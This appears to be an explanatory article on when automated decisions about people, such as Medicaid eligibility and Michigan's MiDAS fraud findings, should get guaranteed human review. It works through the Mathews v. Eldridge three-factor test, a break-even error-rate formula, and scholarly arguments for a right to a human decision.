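# When an automated decision about a person should have a guaranteed human reviewer

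## Automated decisions, human review and the three-factor test

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes entirely or almost entirely from that person's data. Public agencies use such software to settle benefit claims and look for fraud. It also helps insurers decide whose treatment to cover, courts decide whom to detain, and work platforms decide whom to remove. Lawyers and policymakers disagree about which of these decisions should have a guaranteed human reviewer, meaning someone who has the power to change the outcome and whose review is required by a rule rather than left to the decider's choice. In the United States, the argument usually starts from a constitutional test that the Supreme Court set out in 1976.

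Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan with a rare inflammatory arthritis, applied in August 2025 for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The state refused her in September. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, a KFF Health News investigation, traced the refusal to the state's eligibility software, which had not registered that she was disabled, so it applied the wrong income formula and put her over the limit. Noon paid cash for her eight daily medicines, one of which keeps her heart rate from spiking, and saw her doctor less often. The state approved her in January 2026, after months of appeals. Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the software, said it had found no anomalies causing routine denials to disabled people, and the state said it knew of no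 widespread problem. Neither would answer detailed questions about Noon.

Michigan's refusal of Noon's application was an adverse decision, meaning one that denies, removes or penalises. Because she qualified, it was also a wrongful denial, which courts call an erroneous deprivation. This raises the question of what Michigan owed her before it sent the letter. A caseworker who read her file might have caught the mistake, since Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, believes the state already had all the information it needed. But when Noon called for help, she found that state workers "didn't know anything about" the programme. Kolosova also thinks something is wrong with a system that relies on individual caseworkers to catch such errors.

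### Deciding, recommending and selecting

The case for a human reviewer depends on what the software does. If its output takes effect without further human action, the software decides. If a person receives the output and must still issue the decision, the software recommends. If it only picks out cases for someone to investigate, the software selects.

One system can do all of this. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find fraud, in a process that the parties to a later lawsuit called "auto-adjudication". As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it, the process ran from a flag to a questionnaire, then to a determination by logic trees, a notice and finally collection. A person could perform any of these stages except generating the questionnaire. Had the software stopped at the flag, it would have been a tool for selecting cases.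 But the agency later acknowledged, according to the magazine Undark, in *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, that most cases between 2013 and 2015 ran from start to finish without any human review. A finding of fraud ended benefits immediately and brought severe penalties. Michigan's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 of these findings, and 93% of them involved no fraud, as the Sixth Circuit, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), recounted. (The Sixth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states.)

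Many systems fall somewhere in between, and an official's involvement in them does not settle who made the decision. Australian law allows officials to cut off a job seeker's income support after repeated failures to meet obligations such as attending appointments. Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for the latest failure had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that the official would also consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances, for example if they had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. Nobody changed the software, so the computer still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded finding no excuse. An official had considered each case, but not whether the penalty was suitable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found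 these cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people before the department paused them in July 2024.

A legal right to review usually applies only to a solely automated decision, one without meaningful human involvement, so the scope of the right depends largely on what counts as "meaningful". *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of such rights, predicts that hybrid human-AI deciders will further blur the line between automated and human decisions.

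### Forms of guarantee

Under pre-decision review, a human must look at the case before the decision takes effect, even if the affected person does nothing. Under review on request, a human looks only if the person asks, usually afterwards. A right to opt out lets people choose a human decider from the start. A ban, the most restrictive form, keeps machines out of a class of decisions. *The right to human decision* lists the major proposals as contesting a decision before a human, opting out and excluding machines. It counts the European Union, China, Canada and the United States among the many governments that have endorsed some version of the idea.

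These forms place the burden on different people. Pre-decision review covers people who never open the letter, but the agency pays for it in every case. Review on request is cheaper because most people do not ask for it, but some do not ask because they do not know there is anything to contest. According to the Sixth Circuit, most of the people Michigan accused through MiDAS learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had run out. Someone who opts out has to know beforehand that a machine will decide, and has to guess whether the machine or a person would treat them better. A ban prevents the machine's mistakes, but leads to more mistakes overall where the machine is more accurate than the officials it would replace.

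Rules can also mix these features. In the late 1960s, New York City offered welfare recipients a review before their payments stopped, but only if they requested it. The Supreme Court had to decide whether this review was enough.

### Goldberg v. Kelly

City residents who received aid under two welfare programmes brought the case. Officials had threatened to end Altagracia Guzman's payments because she had not cooperated in suing her estranged husband, but she argued that the policy did not apply to her. They had stopped Juan DeJesus's payments because he refused treatment for drug addiction, but he said he did not use drugs.

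After the recipients sued, the city adopted a procedure with substantial human review. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient and could recommend termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient received a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could support the request with a written statement. If that official also agreed, aid stopped at once. Recipients could have a full hearing before an independent state officer only after aid stopped, and those who won received back payment.

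In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitled welfare recipients to be heard in person before their benefits stopped. Justice William Brennan's opinion required notice with reasons, a chance to present evidence orally and confront adverse witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. Brennan's main ground was that cutting off aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". He also thought written submissions were poorly suited to these disputes, because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and the outcome often depended on whom the official believed.

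Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that the ruling would hurt the poor. He argued that a government that cannot easily stop payments will investigate exhaustively before it starts them, and that many needy people "will never get on the rolls". His warning applies to Noon, who was an applicant. *Goldberg* protected people whose payments had already begun, and the claim that came before the Court six years later also concerned existing payments.

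### Mathews v. Eldridge

George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to tell him it had tentatively found that he was no longer disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency stood by its finding, and the Social Security Administration accepted it.

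Eldridge could have asked for reconsideration and, if that failed, for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Instead he sued, demanding a hearing of the *Goldberg* kind before his benefits stopped. Two lower courts agreed with him. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that deciding what due process requires generally means considering three factors:

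1. the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose if the government acts;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will lead to an "erroneous deprivation", and how much an extra or different safeguard would probably help;
3. the government's interest, which covers the job the agency is doing and the money and administrative work that the extra or different safeguard would require.

This is the three-factor test. Powell gave no weights and no common unit, a gap that a break-even formula can partly fill.

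Eldridge had a weaker private interest than the welfare recipients, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. A worker who loses them may still have savings, a spouse's wages or other public aid. Powell conceded that the difference "can be overstated". Disability recipients had to be unable to work, their families typically had modest means, and they waited more than a year after the cut-off for a decision following a hearing.

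The majority also thought the risk of error was lower than in welfare cases. Whether a worker is still disabled depends mostly on reports from doctors who have examined him, and doctors can convey their findings well in writing, whereas welfare officials often had to judge credibility. Before stopping payment, the disability agency told recipients its tentative reasons, opened the file to their representatives and took new evidence. The majority gave little weight to statistics on how often appeals succeeded. In weighing the government's interest, Powell considered the cost of extra hearings and of paying ineligible people while they waited. He expected nearly everyone to request a hearing if payments continued until it was held. He wrote that this money might in the end "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

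This reasoning also applies to software. Powell wrote that procedural rules should follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Under that standard, one wrongly refused applicant, however badly hurt, is weak evidence that a procedure is inadequate, but a fault that recurs whenever a program misreads the same kind of record could be strong evidence.

Human judgement was also taken for granted in both cases. A physician and a trained evaluator assessed Eldridge's condition, and a federal examiner reviewed their finding, but he was asking for more. A person refused by a fully automated system gets less human judgement than either he or the New York recipients already had. Yet the three factors do not require the added safeguard to be a human. If a cheap check against the state's own disability records would have prevented Noon's refusal more reliably than a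 caseworker, the check is the better safeguard under the test.

### Where the test applies

Due process in this sense restrains only government, and only when it deprives someone of a "liberty" or "property" interest. The Court recognised in *Goldberg* that statutory benefits count as property for people who qualify for them. The rule still applies when a state hires a contractor. In 2024 a federal judge held that Tennessee, which runs Medicaid on a system that Deloitte built, had violated the Constitution and federal law, KFF Health News reported.

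The MiDAS litigation had more mixed results. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit held that claimants had adequately alleged a violation of due process, but in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) the same court ruled against the four remaining plaintiffs. A separate class action in the state courts ended in a settlement, which the State of Michigan announced in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

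The Due Process Clause does not bind a private insurer that refuses treatment or a delivery platform that closes a driver's account, so any right to review has to come from a statute, a regulator or a contract. The test's reasoning still applies, because the patient has something to lose, the insurer's procedure has some rate of error, and a reviewer costs money. The main difference is how far to trust the decider. Powell gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgement of welfare administrators that their procedures were fair, and Brennan could point to the state's own interest in paying eligible people. A company that keeps the money it declines to pay has a weaker interest in paying them, so legislators who apply the test to private deciders have less reason to defer to them.

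### Two kinds of error

A system that grants and refuses can make two kinds of error. A wrongful denial withholds a benefit from someone who should have received it, or penalises someone who should have been spared. A wrongful grant lets through someone who should have been stopped. American benefit programmes have made many errors of both kinds, with and without software. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 11% of unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, about $100 billion, were fraudulent. It also cites federal figures for 2023 in which nearly half of food-aid denials were improper or lacked adequate notice. The second figure is an upper bound on wrongful denials, because it can include people whom officials rightly refused but failed to inform properly.

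An average accuracy figure counts false fraud findings and missed frauds together. Suppose an agency runs 100,000 claims through a fraud detector, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. The detector flags 1,500 claims as fraudulent, but only 105 of those are. It has wrongly flagged 1,395 claims and missed 895 frauds, which makes 2,290 errors. Its accuracy is therefore 97.7%, while a program that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. Of the detector's fraud findings, 93% are false, the same proportion that the Auditor General found in the MiDAS cases.

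The three-factor test treats wrongful denials and wrongful grants differently. It counts a wrongful denial as an "erroneous deprivation", but counts a wrongful grant only as a cost, under the government's interest. Human review also focuses on denials, because people contest refusals but hardly anyone contests a payment they should not have received. A reviewer who sees only adverse decisions can reverse wrongful denials, and can mistakenly turn a correct refusal into a wrongful grant, but will never see the fraudulent claims that the software approved.

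## The case for weighing benefit against cost

Human reviewers cost money and take time, and they sometimes turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Supporters of balancing therefore want rules to guarantee a reviewer only where the harm that review prevents outweighs its expense and the harm it causes. Powell wrote in his *Mathews* opinion that at some point the benefit of another safeguard, to the individual and to society, "may be outweighed by the cost".

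Even someone who gave no weight to saving taxpayers' money would have a reason to send reviewers where they help most. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year and can afford to review 10,000 of them. If it reviews decisions that the software gets wrong one time in five, the reviewers will see 2,000 wrongful denials. If it reviews decisions with one error in 500, they will see 20. Covering every decision would take ten times as many reviews, and the money for them might come from the budget for staff who process applications like Noon's.

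### Deriving the break-even error rate

The Supreme Court never wrote the three-factor test as an equation, but others have read it formally. Judge Richard Posner, as Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), reports, describes the test as minimising the sum of two costs, those of wrong decisions and those of running the procedure. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge* turns the test into an interactive model. On Posner's reading, a rule for human review follows from six quantities, none of which the Court defined in this way:

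- *e*, the automated error rate, or the share of adverse decisions that are wrongful denials;
- *d*, the correction rate, or the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer puts right;
- *f*, the false override rate, or the share of correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones;
- *L*, the loss from a wrongful denial;
- *G*, the loss from a false override, such as a benefit paid to someone who does not qualify;
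- *C*, the cost of one review, including the cost of delay.

Without review, the expected loss from an adverse decision is *eL*. With review, some of that loss remains, because the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the errors. That leaves *e*(1 − *d*)*L*. The reviewer also overturns some correct decisions, which adds (1 − *e*)*fG*, and the review itself costs *C*. Review lowers the total when

*e*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *e*)*fG* + *C* < *eL*

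which rearranges to

*edL* − (1 − *e*)*fG* > *C*.

The left side is the harm that review prevents minus the harm it causes. Solving for *e* shows that review pays when the automated error rate is above

(*C* + *fG*) / (*dL* + *fG*).

This is the break-even error rate. In the three-factor test, *L* stands for the private interest, *e* for the risk of error, *d* for the value of the safeguard, and *C* and *G* mostly for the government's interest.

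As an invented example, suppose a review costs $100, a wrongful denial and a false override each cost $5,000, and the reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct ones. The break-even error rate is then $200 divided by $2,600, or about 7.7%. If the software errs in 10% of 1,000 adverse decisions, the reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 wrongful denials, which saves $250,000, and wrongly overturns 18 of the 900 correct decisions, which loses $90,000. After paying $100,000 for the reviews, society is $60,000 better off. If the software errs in 5% of the decisions, the same reviews leave society $70,000 worse off.

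Changing one figure at a time shows what the result depends on. All the figures in this table are invented too.

| Change from the first example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| The reviewer corrects one error in ten (*d* = 0.1) | 33% |
| Review is free (*C* = 0) | 3.8% |
| A wrongful denial costs $50,000 (*L*) | 0.8% |
| A false override costs $1 million (*G*) | 89% |

Whether review helps depends heavily on the reviewer's skill. At a 10% error rate, a reviewer who corrects only one error in ten would fix 10 of the 100 wrongful denials but overturn 18 correct decisions, so the agency would do better without the review even if it were free. Review can also cost more than it saves when the stakes are small. If a wrongly imposed fine costs someone $150 and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, a $100 review would save only $75 on average even if every fine were wrong.

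The error rate also depends on which decisions get reviewed. In *Mathews*, the parties offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% among reconsidered decisions that people had appealed. If these were error rates, the first example's threshold would justify reviewing the appealed decisions but not every decision. Someone weighing benefit against cost might therefore favour review on request where pre-decision review is too expensive. Reversal rates are a poor substitute for error rates, though. Recipients could submit new evidence at any stage, and 30% to 40% of the appealed cases in 1973 involved a new medical examination, so some reversals may have reflected facts that the first official didn't have. Conversely, the overall rate leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed.

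### Applying the formula to MiDAS

Weighing benefit against cost clearly supports review in the case of MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection software. Judge Alice Batchelder described how it worked in her partial dissent from the Sixth Circuit's 2023 ruling. An investigation could start with a former employer's objection, which the agency accepted without question, or with a calculation that spread a person's earnings evenly over the 13 weeks of a quarter. Batchelder gave the example of a woman who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 each week, so her January benefits would look improper.

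The agency then sent a form that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and, separately, why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Answering "No" to the question about intent had no effect. MiDAS found fraud if the person chose "I needed the money" as their reason, said that someone else had filed or certified the claim, or did not reply within ten days. Only the answer "Other" took the case out of the automated process. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, most of the automated findings followed a failure to respond, probably because MiDAS searched back six years and the agency wrote to whatever address it had on file.

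People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1% a month. Batchelder calculated that $400 in benefits could become a debt of $3,232 after four years. Kristin Mendyk, one of the people who sued, did not learn that she supposedly owed $32,758 until she tried to claim unemployment benefits again. By then the agency had seized her tax refunds and taken money from her wages.

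An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the state acknowledged the 93% error rate in the Auditor General's audit only for findings that no human had reviewed. Batchelder wrote that people had since questioned the rate. She also cited state evidence that MiDAS was involved in 67,740 fraud findings. The plaintiffs said at least half of those were wrong.

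The case for review holds even if the 93% error rate does not apply to all 67,740 findings. At that rate, about 20,900 of the 22,427 audited findings were false. If every other finding was correct, the overall error rate was still 31%, four times the threshold in the first example. If the audit also counted twice as many false findings as there really were, the rate was about 15%, still well above the threshold. In the invented example, where a false finding causes a $5,000 loss, a reviewer who caught only one error in ten would need a 33% error rate to break even. But many of Michigan's penalties were between $10,000 and $50,000. If a false finding costs $20,000 and the other figures stay the same, that reviewer breaks even at an error rate of 9.5%.

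The agency may have seen the costs differently. Batchelder noted that its operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS. An agency that counts penalties as income and ignores the losses of the people who pay them will count both salaries and lost penalties as costs of review. The formula fairly represents the three-factor test only if *L* is the accused person's loss, no matter who does the calculation.

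The lawsuit also alleged that about half of the fraud findings were still wrong after the agency brought people back into the process. Even very good reviewers could leave that error rate. Suppose 93 out of 100 findings are false, and a reviewer cancels 86 of the false ones and none of the true ones. Seven false findings and seven true ones remain, so half of what is left is wrong, although the reviewer has corrected 92% of the errors. Calculating the correction rate would require knowing how many findings the reviewers cancelled and which of those were false.

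### What the courts decided about MiDAS

The litigation led to payments and some criticism of the software, but it did not establish a general right to a human reviewer. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that a federal suit by the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several accused people ended in a settlement.

In *Cahoo*, another federal suit, the people accused of fraud sued agency officials personally. Qualified immunity protects officials in such cases from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit dismissed the plaintiffs' claims of unequal treatment and unlawful seizure but let their due process claim continue. It applied the three factors to the allegations, which it had to accept as true at that stage. It found that the plaintiffs had a significant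 interest in their benefits, wages and tax refunds, that a 93% error rate created a "profound possibility" of wrongful deprivations, and that the government's interest in saving money did not remove the need for adequate notice.

By 2023 the evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost ongoing benefits. The agency had taken their money months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal. The Sixth Circuit gave the two remaining officials immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices and appeals were inadequate. It did not decide whether they were inadequate, and the appeal did not cover the legality of automated findings. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton, writing for the majority, said the court would have ruled the same way if staff had handled every step. But he also thought it made no sense to let a program make findings that depend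 on what a person intended.

The class action in the state courts, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), relied on Michigan's own constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead, holding for the first time, by four votes to three, that people can collect damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution if state law offers no other remedy (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022). The state agreed in October to pay $20 million, but not everyone it had wrongly accused could claim a share (Michigan Public, 2022), and a judge did not give final approval until fifteen months later (Bridge Michigan). Reviewing all 67,740 findings in advance would have cost about $6.8 million at a hypothetical price of $100 each.

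### Errors repeated at scale

Citron argues that courts will get the balance wrong if they weigh the cost of examining software against the benefit in a single case. To show that a program applies the wrong rule, a person may need an expert to decipher its code, and a court would probably decide that this costs more than one person's benefits are worth. But if the expert finds the fault, programmers can fix it once, and everyone whose case comes later gains at almost no extra cost.

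Suppose the expert costs $200,000 and the fault costs each person it affects $5,000. In a single case, the cost is 40 times the benefit. But if the fault would otherwise affect 2,000 people, finding it saves $10 million. Citron contrasts this with *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the Supreme Court refused to require full hearings for temporary school suspensions, partly because schools would have had to pay for one with every suspension.

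She wants courts to compare the fixed cost of finding a fault with the errors that finding it would prevent in all future cases. A balancer can accept this, since Powell also looked to cases in general. The difficulty is choosing which cases to group together. Suppose software makes 100,000 refusals, of which 2% are wrong, but 900 of the 1,000 refusals involving a particular kind of disability record are wrong. By the first example's threshold, the 2% average does not justify review but the group's 90% error rate does, so an agency that looked only at the average would miss this group.

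Accepting Citron's point does not always strengthen the case for a human reviewer. An agency pays for review in every case, as a school does for hearings, but pays only once to correct the code. Someone who weighs costs and benefits across future cases may therefore prefer to spend the money on finding the fault. Reviewers can still help find it if someone collects their corrections and looks for patterns, in which case correcting a single $150 fine could be worth far more than $150.

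However, reviewers may not be able to see the fault. According to Citron, programmers changed more than 900 rules when they built Colorado's benefits system. She imagines a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. The system does not count her as homeless, which can reduce her food aid. A caseworker might have made an entry error, or the code might violate federal law by excluding people who have stayed with relatives. The system kept no record of how it reached each decision, so nobody could easily tell which. Citron also expects hearing officers to trust the computer too much, and warns that "the guarantee of an impartial reviewer may be illusory". Missing records and this automation bias both lower the correction rate, which raises the break-even rate. Someone weighing benefit against cost would conclude that the agency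 should keep better records before it hires more reviewers.

A balancer has more difficulty with very large security interests. Citron reports that more than half of the tens of thousands of possible terrorist watch-list matches sent for checking between 2003 and January 2006 identified the wrong person. She still expects courts to refuse hearings on the matching software, because of the government's interest in preventing terrorism and the cost of experts. The formula can also rule out review. If a false override costs $1 million, review is not justified until the error rate reaches 89%, and a higher cost moves that threshold closer to 100%. A balancer can reply that *G* is the average loss from wrongly clearing someone who belongs on the list, which is much less than the loss from an attack if few of those people would carry one out. But the government keeps secret the evidence needed to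 estimate that average.

### Values other than accuracy

Jerry Mashaw made a more basic objection in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), published the same year as the *Mathews* decision. He argued that the Court had emphasised technique over questions of value and should have considered the different theories of value behind due process. The formula is open to the same criticism because it counts only errors and costs. If an official hears one person out and nobody listens to another, the formula treats them equally as long as both decisions are correct. It therefore leaves out the idea that dignity requires a human decision.

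Even the size of a loss is partly a moral judgement. Losing $5,000 does more harm to a family without savings than to a government department. People may also think that falsely accusing someone of fraud is ten times as bad as letting a dishonest person keep the same amount. Making *L* ten times as large lowers the break-even rate from 7.7% to 0.8%, even though the software and the reviewers are the same. The three-factor test does not determine whether the right multiple is one, ten or a hundred.

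Balancers can reasonably reply that the formula can include a value *V* for the hearing itself, whatever its outcome. Powell wrote that financial cost alone was not "a controlling weight", and he counted society's greater assurance that an action is just among the benefits of a safeguard. With *V* added, review is worth guaranteeing when *edL* − (1 − *e*)*fG* + *V* is greater than *C*. In the first example, a *V* of more than $200 would justify guaranteeing review even for software that never makes a mistake. Legislators who refuse to name such a figure still imply one when they pay for hearings about welfare but not about parking fines.

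This reply saves the method but makes it somewhat less useful, because measuring error rates will not settle a disagreement about whether being heard is worth $20 or $2,000. The formula helps most when people roughly agree on the values but disagree about how well the software and the reviewers perform.

### Who has to supply the numbers

The formula is also hard to use when nobody knows the error rate. The agency has the records but may have little reason to look for mistakes that bring in money, and in Michigan the audit came after the accusations.

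Balancing at least lets the answer change when the facts change. *Adaptable Due Process*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, argues that courts may have to weigh the *Mathews* factors again for welfare recipients because of hard-to-challenge automated eligibility decisions, new work requirements and cuts to legal aid. Eldridge's loss in 1976 therefore does not settle what an agency owes someone who is denied benefits by software today.

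Someone who weighs benefit against cost could also put the burden of proof on the agency, so that every adverse decision gets a reviewer until the agency shows that the error rate is below break-even. For MiDAS, checking a random sample of 100 unreviewed findings at $100 each would have cost only $10,000, and if the audit's 93% was right, about 93 of them would have been false. Software with an error rate closer to break-even would need a larger sample. Eight errors in 100 decisions could mean a true error rate from about 4% to 15%. If the break-even rate is 7.7%, that sample is too small to tell whether the true rate is below it, so whether people get a reviewer would depend on who has the burden of proof.

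## The case for a human decision as a right

Someone weighing costs and benefits can put a value on being heard, but large enough costs will still outweigh it. Some legal scholars reject that tradeoff and hold that in serious matters the state owes people a decision by another human being, even if a machine would be just as accurate or more so.

Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people should be able to explain their case, have a human judge it, receive an explanation of the judgment, and appeal. He draws partly on *Goss v. Lopez*, in which the Supreme Court required schools to tell pupils the charges, explain the evidence and listen to their side, even for a suspension of only ten days. Pasquale knows of no top court that has decided whether a human must do these things. He thinks the requirement is implicit,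 because every case in this line involved humans confronting humans. That is weak evidence, since judges in 1975 had only human decision-makers to consider.

Pasquale also thinks people should not be able to sell the right. He imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program search their social media and end their benefits, without appeal, if it finds signs that they can work. A libertarian would let claimants accept, but Pasquale wants courts to reject such deals even if some calculation showed that claimants would be better off. His right is therefore stronger than the option to choose a human decider, which *The right to human decision* describes as one form of the right.

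Supporters disagree mostly about how far the right should extend. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) would keep a human involved in a very large number of decisions, spanning credit approval, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services. Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, considers whether the right could become an international human right, and compares the arguments for it with the justifications that lawmakers gave for earlier new rights. That comparison requires evidence of lawmakers' reasons as well as their endorsements. The African Union, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of the right, but European lawmakers left little evidence of why they adopted an early version in 1995.

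Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) is the most thorough attack on the idea. People choose the data and design the software behind every automated decision, so Huq reads the right as a demand for human judgement after the software has classified a particular person. He examines four justifications for it (accuracy, participation and reasons, treatment as an individual, and wider social effects) and finds none sufficient. He does not rely on the word "dignity" alone, citing a survey that found Supreme Court justices using it in five senses.

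### Being heard and given reasons

Pasquale argues that people should plead their case to someone who can feel what is at stake, such as the boredom and violence of prison or the "brutal need" that follows a loss of benefits. His argument assumes that a person facing a serious loss is entitled to answer the case against them, and that they have been heard only if the listener understands what the loss would mean. He also takes from *Morgan v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about administrative hearings, the rule that whoever hears a case must also decide it. Under that rule, an agency could not have staff collect people's statements and then leave the decision to a program.

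According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), giving reasons for a decision respects the autonomy of the person affected and also restrains the official, who worries about reputation, colleagues' approval and being overruled. Software has none of these worries, so having to produce an explanation would not restrain it in the same way.

Huq doubts that the law gives people a general right to reasons. The Supreme Court typically declines to hear cases without saying why, and police often stop people without giving an explicit justification. He adds that designers build reasons into software when they choose its data and goals. These points limit the argument but do not defeat it. When a higher court declines a case, it usually leaves in place another court's reasoned decision. And a designer's reasons may not address the case at hand. Whoever made MiDAS spread earnings evenly over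 a quarter may have had a reason, but it did not address the situation of a woman who had only started work in March.

His argument is stronger when he questions whether a human hearing is more respectful. An official may rank people hastily, expose their failings or dislike them. Welfare recipients, who already face stigma, might prefer a machine that does not judge them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a study in which people thought legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. Such attitudes may change. Huq suspects that our children will find automated decisions ordinary, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public may in time call for decisions by AI. If the right is based on people's preferences, it should let them choose the machine, which Pasquale's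 version would not.

One version of the argument for this right holds that a state can claim its citizens' allegiance only if they take part, as equals, in decisions about them. Huq does not find this compelling, but says he cannot fully answer it without a theory of what makes a state legitimate.

He was writing about tools that predict outcomes from past data. Language models can now read a claimant's letter and answer it in ordinary words. Supporters of a right to a human decision can therefore no longer rely on machines being unable to respond, and have to show that understanding a loss requires being able to suffer it.

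### Being judged by someone who could stand in one's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base the case for human judgement on equality between citizens. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, by the same process and with the same consequences. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of god". They conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants, because a machine that cannot go to prison cannot judge a citizen as an equal, however accurate it is.

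Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role reversal matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in another way. One such end might be to discourage favouritism by officials, who have less reason to favour their own class if they are bound by their own rulings. A machine that belongs to no class may not need that check.

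The argument also depends on how likely it must be that a judge could be judged in turn. If the possibility has to be realistic, many human officials fail the test. A Medicaid caseworker with a secure salary, for example, may never need Medicaid. If a remote possibility is enough, the legislators and programmers who wrote the rules are vulnerable too, and a machine that applies those rules might pass. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that the person who judges the case must be vulnerable, whoever wrote the rules. That answer works best for juries, their main example, because jurors are ordinary citizens, and is less convincing for a benefits office.

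If the role-reversal argument is right, review on request is not enough, because a machine still judges everyone who doesn't ask. The argument requires either human review before the decision or a ban on automating it.

### Having someone answerable

People who lose their liberty or income may want someone to defend the decision and take the blame if it is wrong. Pasquale argues that a machine cannot do this, because it feels no regret and no penalty hurts it. He cites a warning by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors that companies could use robots as "liability shields".

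A human reviewer can shield the same companies from blame. Crootof and colleagues say that a reviewer can fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the reviewer becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs blame that belongs to the people who designed or bought the system. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The US Navy charged him with homicide, and later set aside almost $500 million to fit its destroyers with a revised version of the same system.

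Answerability also does not require a reviewer in every case. Legislators could make whoever approved MiDAS liable for its false findings, and that official would have had more power to prevent them than any clerk. People accused of fraud did find Michigan officials to blame and sued them personally, but the last two defendants had immunity. However, a senior official cannot easily tell one accused person why the finding against her was right. Answerability therefore gives some support to review on request, by someone who can explain the decision or change it.

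### Treatment as an individual

Another argument is that the state should judge people by their own conduct, whereas software assesses them by their resemblance to others. Huq connects this argument with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea of dignity in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down hijacked planes. Huq objects that officials generalise too, that software can take individual facts into account, and that governments already use population statistics to justify rules such as compulsory seat belts.

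Huq takes the argument more seriously when a decision blames someone for a past act. He imagines a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the screen's actual colour. The owner, who is out and guesses blue from the odds, would guess the same whatever the colour was. Penalties based only on odds do not deter wrongdoing, because they would fall on the same people whatever they had done. He still rejects a general right, because deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's, and most government tools make predictions rather than establish past facts.

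Fraud findings are an exception to his second point. MiDAS would have treated the woman who started work in March as earning in January whether or not she had. His first point overlooks her interest in not being blamed on evidence that would look the same if she were innocent. Still, a human who saw only her quarterly total would have had no more information than the software had. She needed someone to obtain her weekly pay records, which either a person or a program could then have used.

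### Room for mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy easier. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Mercy means sparing someone whom the rule would punish. If an agency programmed its software to waive the penalty for anyone who missed a morning appointment and turned up later, it would just be adopting a milder rule.

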